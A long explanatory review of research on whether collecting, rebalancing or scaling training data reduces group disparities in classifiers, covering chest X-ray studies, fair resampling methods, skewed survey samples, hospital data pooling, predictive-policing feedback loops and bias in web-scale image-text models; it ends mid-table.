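The best-known medical evidence for balanced data comes from Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained neural networks to detect 14 chest diseases and varied the share of women's images from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. They kept the number of images and the number of cases of each disease constant. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data and measured AUC separately for men and women.

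Networks trained only on men's X-rays did worse on women, and those trained only on women's did worse on men. Even when a quarter of the images came from the minority sex, average performance for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. But networks trained on a balanced set performed about as well for each sex as networks trained only on that sex. Replacing half of the images in an all-male set with women's images therefore improved performance for women without measurably reducing it for men. The pattern held for three network designs and in a second collection of X-rays.

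A statistically significant drop can still be small. When Ceccon and colleagues removed 80% of the women from training data drawn from the same main collection, the gap in false negative rates barely changed.

A more recent paper, *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025), helps explain why balance matters in some cases and not in others. Using chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, the researchers kept the number of training examples fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. They divided each data set in many ways, including by sex, age, ethnicity and type of image. A model for detecting fluid around the lungs was equally accurate for older patients whether or not its training data included any, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on images from that source.

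Differences in how the model represented the groups internally predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share of the data. Before its final layer, a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers. If men and women with the same diagnosis produce similar lists, the final layer can apply what it learned from one sex to the other. The usual explanations were less useful, since neither groups that were scarce in the model's earlier training nor groups with poor initial accuracy consistently gained from a larger share.

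Alloula and colleagues prove a version of this for two classifiers that use the same internal representation but train on different mixes:

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

The distance ε is 0 if the two groups' representations have identical distributions for cases with the same outcome, and 1 if they do not overlap at all. If ε is 0.02 and changing the mix of groups shifts overall accuracy by 1 percentage point, neither group's accuracy can change by more than 5 points.

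A developer can measure this distance before collecting more examples. In two large radiology models, images taken with different procedures or from different angles were further apart than images of patients of different sexes or ethnic groups. As predicted, balancing the training data by sex or ethnicity had little effect, while balancing it by procedure or angle raised average accuracy across groups by 2 to 3 percentage points.

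These findings limit Larrazabal and colleagues' conclusion more than they contradict it. In most of their experiments, Alloula and colleagues retrained only the final layer of a model that had already seen both groups. Larrazabal and colleagues retrained the whole network, so a network trained on men had less chance to learn what disease looks like in women. When Alloula and colleagues retrained whole networks, the effect of a group's share of the training data was up to ten times as large. Both results suggest that balance matters most when a developer is training a model to recognize the basic features of the images, and less when adapting a model that already recognizes them.

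Face data also support balancing. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025), a data set built to fill demographic gaps more than halved the largest difference in true positive rate between racial groups, compared with two other face data sets. Those data sets may differ in more than their mix of people, however. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) studies methods that compress a large training set into a small artificial one. It finds that the increase in bias came from imbalance combined with differences between groups, and that neither could explain it alone, which fits Alloula and colleagues' account.

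### Discarding examples from the majority

A developer who can't collect more data can balance a training set by discarding examples from the larger group. Judging by the lender's learning curves, this seems pointless. If the lender kept 1,000 examples from each group, the gap would shrink from 0.072 to 0.030, but only because group A's error would rise from 0.121 to 0.163 while group B's would stay the same.

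Discarding examples sometimes improves real classifiers for the worst-served group, because the classifiers were learning a misleading shortcut from those examples. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs used to train classifiers to recognize blond hair. It has 22,880 images of blond women but only 1,387 of blond men, so a network can do well by associating blond hair with women. Keeping only 1,387 images of each combination of sex and hair color removes that association but discards about 97% of the data.

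The table shows accuracy on the worst-served combination in four data sets. Group DRO, the more elaborate method, keeps all the data but gives extra weight during training to whichever combination currently has the highest error.

| | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| Discarding until all combinations are equal | 85.6% | 89.1% | 71.8% | 68.9% |
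| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 69.9% | 78.0% |

Discarding data matched the elaborate method, within the margin of error, on every dataset except MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Classifiers can take a shortcut there because words such as "never" often signal a contradiction, but only about 7% of the examples contain such a word. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues think that a classifier still needs the rest of the data to learn the task, so discarding most of it hurts as much as removing the shortcut helps.

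The other successes may also depend on earlier training. All the networks had already learned from large collections of images or text, so a few thousand examples could be enough to adapt them. The lender's classifier would start without that training.

The result depends on which examples the developer discards. Discarding examples to equalize only the outcomes, without balancing the groups, reduced worst-case accuracy on CivilComments from 61.3% to 51.2%. When the data used to choose among trained models lacked group labels, worst-case accuracy fell by 10 points for the discarding method and by 16 for ordinary training. A developer who can record group membership for only some examples should therefore start with the data used to choose among models.

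*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical explanation that applies to simple classifiers that draw a boundary midway between the nearest examples on each side. If extreme values are common, a larger group will contain more extreme examples, which push the boundary toward the smaller group. Making the groups equal in size removes this effect.

### Sending each new batch to the worst-served group

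The lender may not know in advance which group needs more examples. With adaptive sampling, it decides as it goes:

1. Collect a few examples from every group and train a classifier.
2. Measure each group's error on separate examples.
3. Collect the next batch from the group with the highest error.
4. Update the classifier and repeat until the money runs out.

Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, proved that this approach gets close to the lowest possible error for the worst-served group in models such as logistic regression. The remaining gap depends on the number of updates and the size of the smallest group's comparison sample. In a small sample, a few unrepresentative examples can make the wrong group look worst-served.

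Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, deal with that risk by adding an allowance for uncertainty to each group's measured error. The allowance is c/√N, where N is the number of examples collected from the group and c is a constant, and the next batch goes to the group with the highest total. With c = 0.5, a group with a measured error of 10% on 25 examples scores 0.20, and one with 15% on 2,500 examples scores 0.16. The first group gets the next batch, because its low error may be luck. In simulations, a version without any such allowance often settled on the wrong mix of groups.

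They also tested the method on photographs of faces, using a network that classified people as male or female. Accuracy was lowest for Asian people, who made up only 14% of the available images. Adaptive sampling gave the worst-served ethnic group higher accuracy than equal sampling or sampling in the original proportions. However, it uses half of the collected examples to measure error instead of to train the network.

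### Copies and synthetic examples

Copying group B's records is much cheaper than finding new borrowers. If the lender uses each record nine times, both groups have equal weight in training, which no longer favors accuracy on group A over accuracy on group B. But the records still describe only 1,000 people, so copying them does little to reduce variance, and the classifier may memorize details peculiar to those people. Rolf and colleagues found that giving more weight to a scarce group, which has a similar effect to copying, could help when the group's share was very small, but helped less than starting with a well-chosen mix of groups.

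SMOTE, a common alternative to copying, creates artificial rows by mixing the features of similar real ones. *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies, 2021) found that standard SMOTE can make discrimination worse because it balances the number of rows with each outcome without taking groups into account. In the Adult census data, 86% of high earners are men, so most of the artificial high earners are men too.

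Their own method, Fair-SMOTE, adds rows to each combination of group and outcome until it is as large as the largest one. To create each new row, it picks a real person at random, finds the two most similar people with the same group and outcome, and mixes the features of all three. The results below are for logistic regression on the Adult data.

| Training data | High earners found | False positive rate | Accuracy | Gap between men and women in high earners found |
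|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | 7% | 83% | 24 points |
| Random copies, outcomes balanced | 74% | 24% | 75% | 34 points |
| Random discarding, outcomes balanced | 74% | 23% | 76% | 36 points |
| SMOTE, outcomes balanced | 70% | 25% | 70% | 37 points |
| Fair-SMOTE | 71% | 25% | 73% | 2 points |

The improvement is large, but the synthetic rows may not account for all of it. Fair-SMOTE also deletes training rows if changing the person's sex would change a model's prediction, as it did for 11% of the Adult rows. The comparison also doesn't include a version that copies real rows until all four combinations are equal in size, so it can't show whether synthetic rows work better than copies.

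Adding fewer synthetic rows can work just as well. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias Through Sampling* (Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Loughran and Mc Daid, 2026) compared nine ways of using Fair-SMOTE's row generator on ten data sets. In the Adult data, the gap in true positive rates between the two racial groups was 13 points. Making all combinations of race and label equal in size reduced the gap to 2 points but lowered accuracy from 82% to 77%. Giving both groups the same share of positive labels, without enlarging the training set, also reduced the gap to 2 points and left accuracy at 82%.

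In the Adult data, the full Fair-SMOTE approach adds about a dozen artificial high-earning women for every real one. Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues warn that artificial rows may not match the true distribution, especially when there are many features. If none of the lender's 1,000 borrowers from group B is self-employed, no mixture of their records will show how self-employed borrowers repay. Collecting records from more real borrowers can supply that information.

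### When targeted collection fails

Targeting a group works poorly if its outcomes are harder to predict. In the lender example, group B's floor of 0.13 is already above group A's current error of 0.121, so adaptive sampling would send every batch to B. The first 1,000 new examples would reduce B's error by 0.019, but the ninth 1,000 would reduce it by only 0.001. With 10,000 records in total, the lender could equalize the errors by holding about 1,500 from A and 8,500 from B. Compared with an even split, that would raise A's error by 2.3 percentage points and lower B's by 0.7.

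In Shekhar and colleagues' experiment on the Adult data, white men had the lowest accuracy although they made up 63% of the records, and logistic regression could reach only about 80.5% for them. To avoid wasting examples on groups that can't improve, they added a term that favors groups whose accuracy is still improving. In a simulation with one group that could not improve further, this raised the other group's accuracy by 4 points without lowering the first group's. Abernethy and colleagues suggest drawing part of each batch from the whole population instead.

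Wrong labels are a more serious problem, because targeted collection then adds more wrong labels for the group it was meant to help. They may also cause adaptive sampling to pick the wrong group.

A group can also be defined so broadly that adding examples helps only some of its members. Suppose group B includes both long-established residents and recent immigrants, and the lender finds its 1,000 new borrowers through branches that mostly serve the long-established residents. Group B's average error may fall and the gap may close, while recent immigrants are refused as often as before. Alloula and colleagues similarly say of their own results that even if the balance between white and non-white patients makes no difference, the balance among the ethnic groups within "non-white" may still matter.

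The skin images contained divisions of this kind. Rolf and colleagues grouped patients by age, but the images came from several medical studies with very different shares of malignant cases. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign. Leaving it out raised AUC on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905. Rolf and colleagues would not have found this improvement by changing only the balance of ages.

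## What happens when the extra data come from a different or a skewed source?

Data from a new source reduce variance, but they may describe different people or come from different equipment or recording habits. The skin images from one medical study and the older Wisconsin court records both caused problems of this kind. The simplest case is estimating an average from an unrepresentative sample, where statisticians can calculate exactly how much the skew reduces accuracy.

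### How much is a skewed sample worth?

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of a sample average is the product of three terms:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

The population has N people and the sample has n. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much the outcome varies from person to person. The correlation, ρ, measures how strongly a person's outcome is related, across the population, to whether that person is in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero, typically around 1/√N. The identity is exact if the recorded answers are correct.

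Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Suppose that 1% of the 231.6 million eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, tell pollsters how they will vote, and that exactly half of all voters support Donald Trump. If 0.95% of Trump's supporters respond and 1.05% of other voters do, ρ is about −0.005, and

error = −0.005 × √99 × 0.5 = −0.025

Using a large 2016 election survey, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Trump and responding to the survey. If all the late polls together reached 1% of voters, which is a rough guess, they collected about 2.3 million responses. With that correlation, the polls would put Trump's support at 47.5% if it were really 50%. A simple random sample of 400 people typically has an error of the same size, so the 2.3 million responses are worth about 400 random ones. But a pollster who treated them as a random sample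 would report a margin of error of less than 0.1 points.

For any skewed sample, the size of an equally accurate random sample is approximately

effective sample size = n/(N − n) × 1/ρ²

Only the sample's share of the population matters here. With a correlation of 0.005, a 1% sample is about as accurate as 400 random responses, whether it contains 1,000 people from a town of 100,000 or 1% of the whole United States. A sample of half the population would be as accurate as 40,000 random responses. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains that people rightly expect a 99% sample to be accurate even if it is somewhat skewed, but that they can't expect this of a sample that is large but covers only a small share of the population.

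Meng also compares a database covering 80% of a population with a 1% random survey that has a 60% response rate. The database gives the more accurate average unless its correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. For a database covering 50% of the population, the limit is about 13 times. Calculating the correlation requires information about the people missing from the sample. Weighting the responses can reduce the correlation, but rarely to the level of a random sample.

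### Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first vaccine dose. In May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses in each round, was 14 points too high. An Axios–Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points. At its worst, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

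*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to this work, objects that Meng's framework leaves out sources of survey error other than sampling bias. For example, people may misreport their vaccinations, and the calculation would wrongly attribute that error to sampling. The reply also argues that the framework doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. This is a reasonable defense of some uses of the data, since a survey that is 17 points too high every week would still measure weekly changes correctly, although it would give the wrong number of unvaccinated people.

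The same pattern appeared in India, where *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37 points in a survey with a median of 25,000 responses and 14 points in one with 2,700. Ordinary surveys can also be inaccurate. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates and found that 29 were significantly wrong, most of them too high.

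### From averages to classifiers

Meng's identity applies to testing a classifier because an error rate is an average of 1s for the people the classifier gets wrong and 0s for those it gets right. Suppose a hospital's test set leaves out many patients who rarely see a doctor, and the classifier is worse at diagnosing them. Its measured error rate will be too low, and if these patients are more common in one group, the measured gap in error rates between groups will be wrong too. A larger test set with the same skew would mainly make the wrong figures look more precise.

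Training is different because a classifier estimates outcomes for people with particular features. Suppose half of adults are graduates, and 80% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates are vaccinated. The true average is 60%, but a survey that reaches three graduates for every non-graduate will give an average of 70%. A classifier trained on that survey can still learn the correct rates of 80% and 40% if it uses education as a feature, and it will then predict that a typical graduate is vaccinated and a typical non-graduate is not.

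Suppose the survey reaches both groups equally, but vaccinated people are twice as likely to respond. The recorded vaccination rates become 89% for graduates and 57% for non-graduates. The classifier will predict that everyone is vaccinated and be wrong about 60% of non-graduates instead of 40%. As with biased labels, more responses will only make this result more certain.

A skewed training set does less harm if the recorded features explain who is missing and the model is flexible enough to use those features. A model with high statistical bias may fit the people who are common in the training set and predict less accurately for everyone else. Meng's paper leaves individual prediction to a sequel, so its effective sample sizes are not estimates of a training set's value.

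### Adding patients from other hospitals

Hospitals often have too few patients to train a model, so developers combine records from several. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, tested the effect of doing this with intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,500 patients to predict which patients would die, and tested it on 400 others. They then added a second hospital's patients to the training set and tested the model at the original hospital again.

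The results depended on the pair of hospitals. With logistic regression, adding patients from hospital 443 raised AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420. Shen and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which a larger training set reduces error, but adding dissimilar patients makes the set less like the patients the model will be used on.

This trade-off can affect two groups differently even if the new source is equally unsuitable for both. Suppose another bank offers our lender 9,000 records from group A and 1,000 from group B, which doubles both samples, and the mismatch adds 0.015 to each group's error. Group B's error falls slightly, from 0.193 to 0.190, because doubling a small sample removes a lot of variance. Group A's error rises from 0.121 to 0.130, because its sample was already large enough that little variance remained. The gap narrows from 0.072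 to 0.060, but mostly because the classifier gets worse for group A.

#### Choosing a similar source

Testing every combination of hospitals would take too long, so Shen and colleagues looked for a quicker way to choose among them. They trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart. If it does this easily, the hospitals' data are very different. The resulting score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUC when a model trained at one hospital was used at the other. Differences in the patients' age, sex, race and death rates had no significant correlation with that change.

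A correlation of −0.30 explains only about 9% of the variation, but the score helped separate the best candidate hospitals from the worst. At hospital 199, a model trained on local patients had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. The effect also depended on the type of model. At hospital 443, a neural network improved slightly even with data from the three least similar hospitals.

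The score was less helpful for reducing differences between groups. Adding the three most similar hospitals narrowed the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 33 points to 5 at hospital 443, but widened it from 20 points to 45 at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues blame small samples for the second result. About 96% of hospital 199's patients were white, so a test set of 400 would include only about seven Black patients.

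In a follow-up experiment with the same 12 hospitals, Tan and colleagues started with 1,000 patients from one hospital and added 1,000 from another. None of three plausible rules for choosing the second hospital predicted whether accuracy would improve for a particular ethnic group. The rules were to pick the hospital with the largest share of patients from that group, the one with the most such patients, or the one whose patients from that group were most similar.

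The measure that did predict accuracy was mean discrepancy, the difference between the share of a group that the model predicts will die and the share that actually dies. If 10% of a group dies and the model predicts death for 4%, the discrepancy is 6 points. At least 6% of the predictions for that group must be wrong, so arithmetic alone guarantees some relationship with accuracy. Measuring mean discrepancy also requires training a model with the new source and testing it on patients with known outcomes, and a developer who has done that can measure accuracy directly.

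Tan and colleagues also tried recalibrating the models, which means adjusting their scores to match observed death rates. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the best, median or worst source for each group.

| | Black patients | White patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best source | +4.2 | +2.3 | +6.1 |
| Median source | +0.6 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
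| Worst source | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Best source, recalibrated | +3.4 | +2.8 | +8.7 |
| Worst source, recalibrated | −5.9 | +1.2 | −13.0 |

They conclude that choosing a good source matters more than recalibrating, and that doing both usually works best. The table supports this only in part. Recalibration improved the worst case for white patients but worsened it for everyone else, perhaps because it relied on just 200 patients, few of whom came from the smaller groups. The "best source" figures are also optimistic, since the best of several noisy results is likely to be partly luck. The median source improved accuracy by about a point.

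### How mixing sources can create a misleading shortcut

Combining two accurate data sets can create a pattern that neither contains on its own. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this with four public collections of chest X-rays, treating each as a hospital. They trained neural networks on images from one hospital to detect a disease, then added training images from a second hospital and tested the networks on both. They measured accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients at each hospital and recorded the lowest of the four figures.

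Adding images from the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). This is surprising because that hospital was one of the two in the test, so adding its images made the training set more like the test set.

This is probably because diseases are more common in some collections than in others. For example, 26% of the images in the CheXpert collection show edema, or fluid in the lungs, compared with 1% in PadChest. In the combined data, any sign that an image came from PadChest is therefore strong evidence against edema. A network that uses this shortcut will be right about nearly all PadChest patients but tend to miss the few who have edema.

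X-ray images make the shortcut easy to learn. A network could identify which of two pairs of collections an image came from with 99.6% accuracy, using a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. Networks trained only to detect disease also encoded enough information to identify the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals absent from their training data.

In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for patients whom the shortcut would classify correctly and fell for those it would misclassify, which is good evidence that the networks used the shortcut. The decision threshold may also have caused some of the harm, since adding many healthy patients lowers a network's scores in general. For pneumonia, the median worst-group accuracy was only 16%, which suggests that many networks rarely predicted the disease. Lowering the threshold could help, but it would not stop a network from scoring similar patients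 at two hospitals differently.

Compton and colleagues did not compare demographic groups. But if a hospital mainly serves one ethnic group and has a lower recorded rate of disease, the same shortcut would produce more false negatives among sick people in that group.

#### Balancing disease rates

One remedy is to discard healthy patients from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates match. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 harmful cases, but the balanced data beat using a single hospital in only 33 of them. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where adding a hospital had helped, probably because it discarded useful images.

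The effect also depended on the disease and the hospital. Adding data nearly always improved detection of an enlarged heart but often worsened detection of pneumonia, which is harder to see. For most diseases, the harm was greatest when the added hospital had a much lower disease rate than the original one. A developer can check for this before training by comparing the share of positive labels in the two sources. A large difference is a reason to try balancing, and to compare the result with a model trained on the original source alone.

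### When decisions determine the next records

A classifier's own decisions can also skew a data set. Police find more crime where they patrol, so a program that sends them to places with many recorded crimes will help produce more records from the same places.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California, with estimates of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but recorded drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. When Lum and Isaac applied a published algorithm from the company PredPol to the police records, it targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups.

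They then simulated a feedback loop by increasing recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police. They fed the new records back into the algorithm, which predicted a growing difference in crime between targeted and untargeted areas.

The Markup (2021), a news organization, points out that the study did not use any of PredPol's actual predictions. In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company objects that it does not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is an important limit on the Oakland result. Victims usually report car thefts no matter where police patrol, so records of car theft depend less on earlier predictions than records of drug crime do.

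#### Why a small difference can grow

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with a simple model. An urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day, the police draw a ball, patrol the matching area and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same color.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start, so the police never learn that the areas are alike. If a patrol discovers crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, the police eventually send every patrol to B, although B would get only 52% of patrols if they were allocated in proportion to crime. In this model, more data makes the allocation worse even though every recorded crime is real.

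Crimes reported by residents greatly reduce the error, because reports come from both areas regardless of where police patrol. Ensign and colleagues emphasize that these reports do not remove the error completely. But by their formula, if reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, area B receives about 54% of patrols, close to the correct share. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both areas, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

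Their remedy is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit an area. Suppose police spend 90 days in area A and 10 in area B, and discover crime on a tenth of the days in each. They record nine crimes in A and one in B. Discarding 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B leaves an average of 0.9 from each, which correctly shows that the areas have equal crime rates. In simulations with the Oakland data, this kept PredPol's predictions near the correct proportions, although they still varied a lot.

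The correction works because the police know how likely they were to visit each area. Most large data sets lack this information, which is why Meng is pessimistic about fixing them with weights. The correction also can't fix records that are wrong for another reason, such as officers making arrests in one area for behavior they ignore in another.

#### The same problem in lending

A lender's decisions also affect its data, because it only learns whether people repay if it approves them. Suppose 55% of applicants with a certain profile would repay in both group A and group B, and the lender approves a group's applicants with this profile if at least half of that group's past borrowers with the profile repaid. If it has 250 such borrowers from group A and 25 from group B, the chance that fewer than half repaid is about 5% for group A and about 31% for group B.

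New defaults will eventually reveal that a lender has wrongly approved a profile, but if it wrongly rejects one, it stops collecting the records that could correct the mistake. A group with few early examples is therefore more likely to be rejected repeatedly because of a chance error, and the lender could collect another million records from approved borrowers without finding out. Approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse would lead to some defaults but provide the missing evidence. The lender would also know the probability of each random approval, so it could weight the new records correctly.

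## Do web-scale datasets and quality filters reduce bias?

Some models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of examples, nearly all copied from the web. At that scale, adding data still improves how a model handles places and languages that are rare online, but it has done much less to weaken stereotypes, such as the association of men with senior jobs. Developers also filter web data for quality, which usually raises accuracy on standard tests but can remove data about the people whom extra data would have helped most.

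### How an image-text model classifies

CLIP, a model OpenAI published in 2021, learned from online images paired with the text that accompanied them. One of its two encoders turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training adjusts both encoders so that an image's list resembles its own caption's list more than those of other captions.

The model can then sort images into categories it wasn't trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes a sentence for each label, such as "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a nurse", and the model picks the sentence most similar to the image. This skips task-specific training, the stage at which a developer could correct labels or reweight groups.

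Small differences in similarity can change the result. The usual calculation multiplies each similarity score by 100 before converting it into a probability. If an image scores 0.27 for one label and 0.25 for the only alternative, the first label gets a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. If the first label's score were 0.24, its probability would be 27%.

Web-scale image datasets have captions instead of recorded outcomes, and captions can be just as biased. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) gives the example of images of women that often appear with derogatory text. A model trained on those pairs will associate women with negative sentiment.

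### Faces labeled as criminals

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 publicly available versions of CLIP. Some were trained on LAION-400M, which has 400 million image-text pairs, and others on LAION-2B-en, which has about 2 billion English pairs. Three model designs had versions trained on each dataset. Two of these designs have about 150 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the third has 428 million. The designs also differ in the size of the square patches they divide an image into.

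The test images showed 597 people from the Chicago Face Dataset, all with neutral expressions and identical gray T-shirts. They had chosen their own race and gender from a fixed list. For each face, the models had to choose among eight labels: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person. Seven of the labels came from OpenAI's bias test, and Birhane and her co-authors added "human being".

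The table shows the share of each group that the models labeled "criminal" after training on 400 million pairs and after training on 2 billion. A photograph of a face can't show whether someone has committed a crime, so the correct share is zero for every group.

| | Smaller model, 16-pixel patches | Smaller model, 32-pixel patches | Larger model, 14-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% | 12% → 77% |
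| Latino men | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% | 2% → 71% |
| White men | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian men | 42% → 10% | 89% → 10% | 0% → 29% |
| Black women | 44% → 33% | 81% → 8% | 21% → 41% |
| Latina women | 21% → 14% | 16% → 1% | 4% → 39% |
| White women | 13% → 21% | 9% → 1% | 2% → 23% |
| Asian women | 7% → 2% | 11% → 0% | 0% → 7% |

With more data, the larger model labeled more people in every group as criminals. The increases were 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men, though the paper's abstract gives them as percentages. Both smaller models labeled people of color as criminals less often with more data. The Mozilla Foundation (2024), where Birhane was an adviser, announced that a larger dataset makes a model more likely to do so, which is true only of the larger model.

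The gaps between groups moved differently from the overall rates. Among men, the gap between Black and white faces grew from 4 points to 16 in the larger model and from 10 to 46 in the smaller model with 32-pixel patches. That smaller model used the label less for both groups, but after training on 400 million pairs it had labelled nearly all men as criminals, which left little room for a gap. Among women, the gap shrank from 31 points to 12 in one smaller model and from 72 to 8 in the other, and hardly changed in the larger one.

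In the larger model, the extra data mostly replaced one offensive label with another for Black men. "Suspicious person" fell by about as much as "criminal" rose, and "human being" changed by only 1 point. "Human being" fell most for White women, by 56 points, compared with 15 for Black women. The models almost never chose the animal labels, whichever dataset they were trained on.

#### What else changed with the size of the dataset

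Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels, wording or models could reverse the results. They see the experiment as evidence that standard choices can produce harmful results and caution against reading too much into the exact figures.

The two datasets also differed in how strictly they were filtered. LAION's creators used an existing CLIP model to discard images that did not match their captions, requiring a similarity of at least 0.3 for the smaller dataset but only 0.28 for the larger one. According to the Mozilla Foundation, hateful and stereotyped text was nearly 12% more common in the larger dataset. That finding comes from an earlier paper by Birhane and others, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023). The paper also reported that the average "criminal" score for Black men's faces rose from 0.22 to 0.65 with the larger dataset, while accuracy on a standard image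 test rose by 1.5 points.

The models trained on more data also trained for longer. Judging by the names of the published versions, they processed 32 to 34 billion pairs, counting repeats, while the others processed about 13 billion. Only one larger design was available, with a single version trained on 2 billion pairs. Its opposite result could be due to its size, its smaller patches or chance. The experiment is good evidence that a fivefold increase in web data doesn't reliably remove racist associations, but weak evidence that the increase causes them.

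### From 1 billion to 100 billion pairs

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind avoided several of these problems in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs and drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter for quality or language. Every model processed 100 billion pairs in training, including repeats, so a model trained on the smallest subset saw each pair about 100 times. This separates the effect of more varied data from the effect of longer training.

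The table gives results for the largest of the three models. Dollar Street contains photographs of household items from homes with different incomes around the world, and GeoDE contains images from different regions.

| Measure | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in recognizing objects in ImageNet, a standard test | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Error in guessing where a Dollar Street photo comes from | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
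| Error in recognizing objects in Dollar Street | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Disparity in accuracy by income, Dollar Street | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| Disparity in accuracy by region, GeoDE | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Random images matched to "Male" rather than "Female" | 86.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% |

Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion image-caption pairs made no significant difference on standard tests, most of which use Western images. It improved results on tests of cultural diversity, especially guessing where a photograph was taken. Results also improved more for captions in less common languages than in common ones, and the difference was greater in larger models.

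We would expect this from the learning curves of small and large groups, since a random sample of 10 billion pairs includes about 3.5 billion in English but only 3.6 million in Telugu.

However, a model can get better at identifying where photographs come from without treating people more equally. The tenfold increase reduced errors in recognizing Dollar Street objects by only 1.2 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that scaling reduced disparities in performance, but their figures support this only weakly. Between 10 billion and 100 billion pairs, the disparity by income fell by 0.9 points in two models and rose by 0.6 in the third. The disparity by region fell in all three, but by 1.2 points at most.

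Larger datasets did not reduce stereotyping. The models matched a random image to "Male" rather than "Female" about 85% of the time at every dataset size. The researchers also showed faces of men and women to the largest model and asked it to choose between two jobs, such as secretary and manager or nurse and doctor. Training on 100 billion image-text pairs did not weaken the association between gender and occupation. These associations are common in web data, unlike Telugu captions, so a model can learn them well from a much smaller sample.

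Changing the mix of languages improved results that had been slow to improve with more data alone. Seven less common languages together made up 0.8% of the data. Raising each of them to 1% substantially improved results for those languages and slightly worsened results for common ones. Maori was so rare that, to reach 1%, its pairs would have to repeat about a thousand times in a training run of 100 billion pairs. Repetition can therefore help even a very scarce group at this scale.

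### Separating data size from model size

Larger datasets often go with larger models, so comparing finished systems can easily confuse their effects. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared the accuracy of 194 image-text models on the worst-served group in two datasets, CelebA and UrbanCars. In CelebA, hair-color classifiers tend to miss blond men. UrbanCars tests whether a model can recognize a country car against a city background, or a city car against a country background, when the picture also contains a misleading object.

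The table shows rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group, CelebA | Worst group, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
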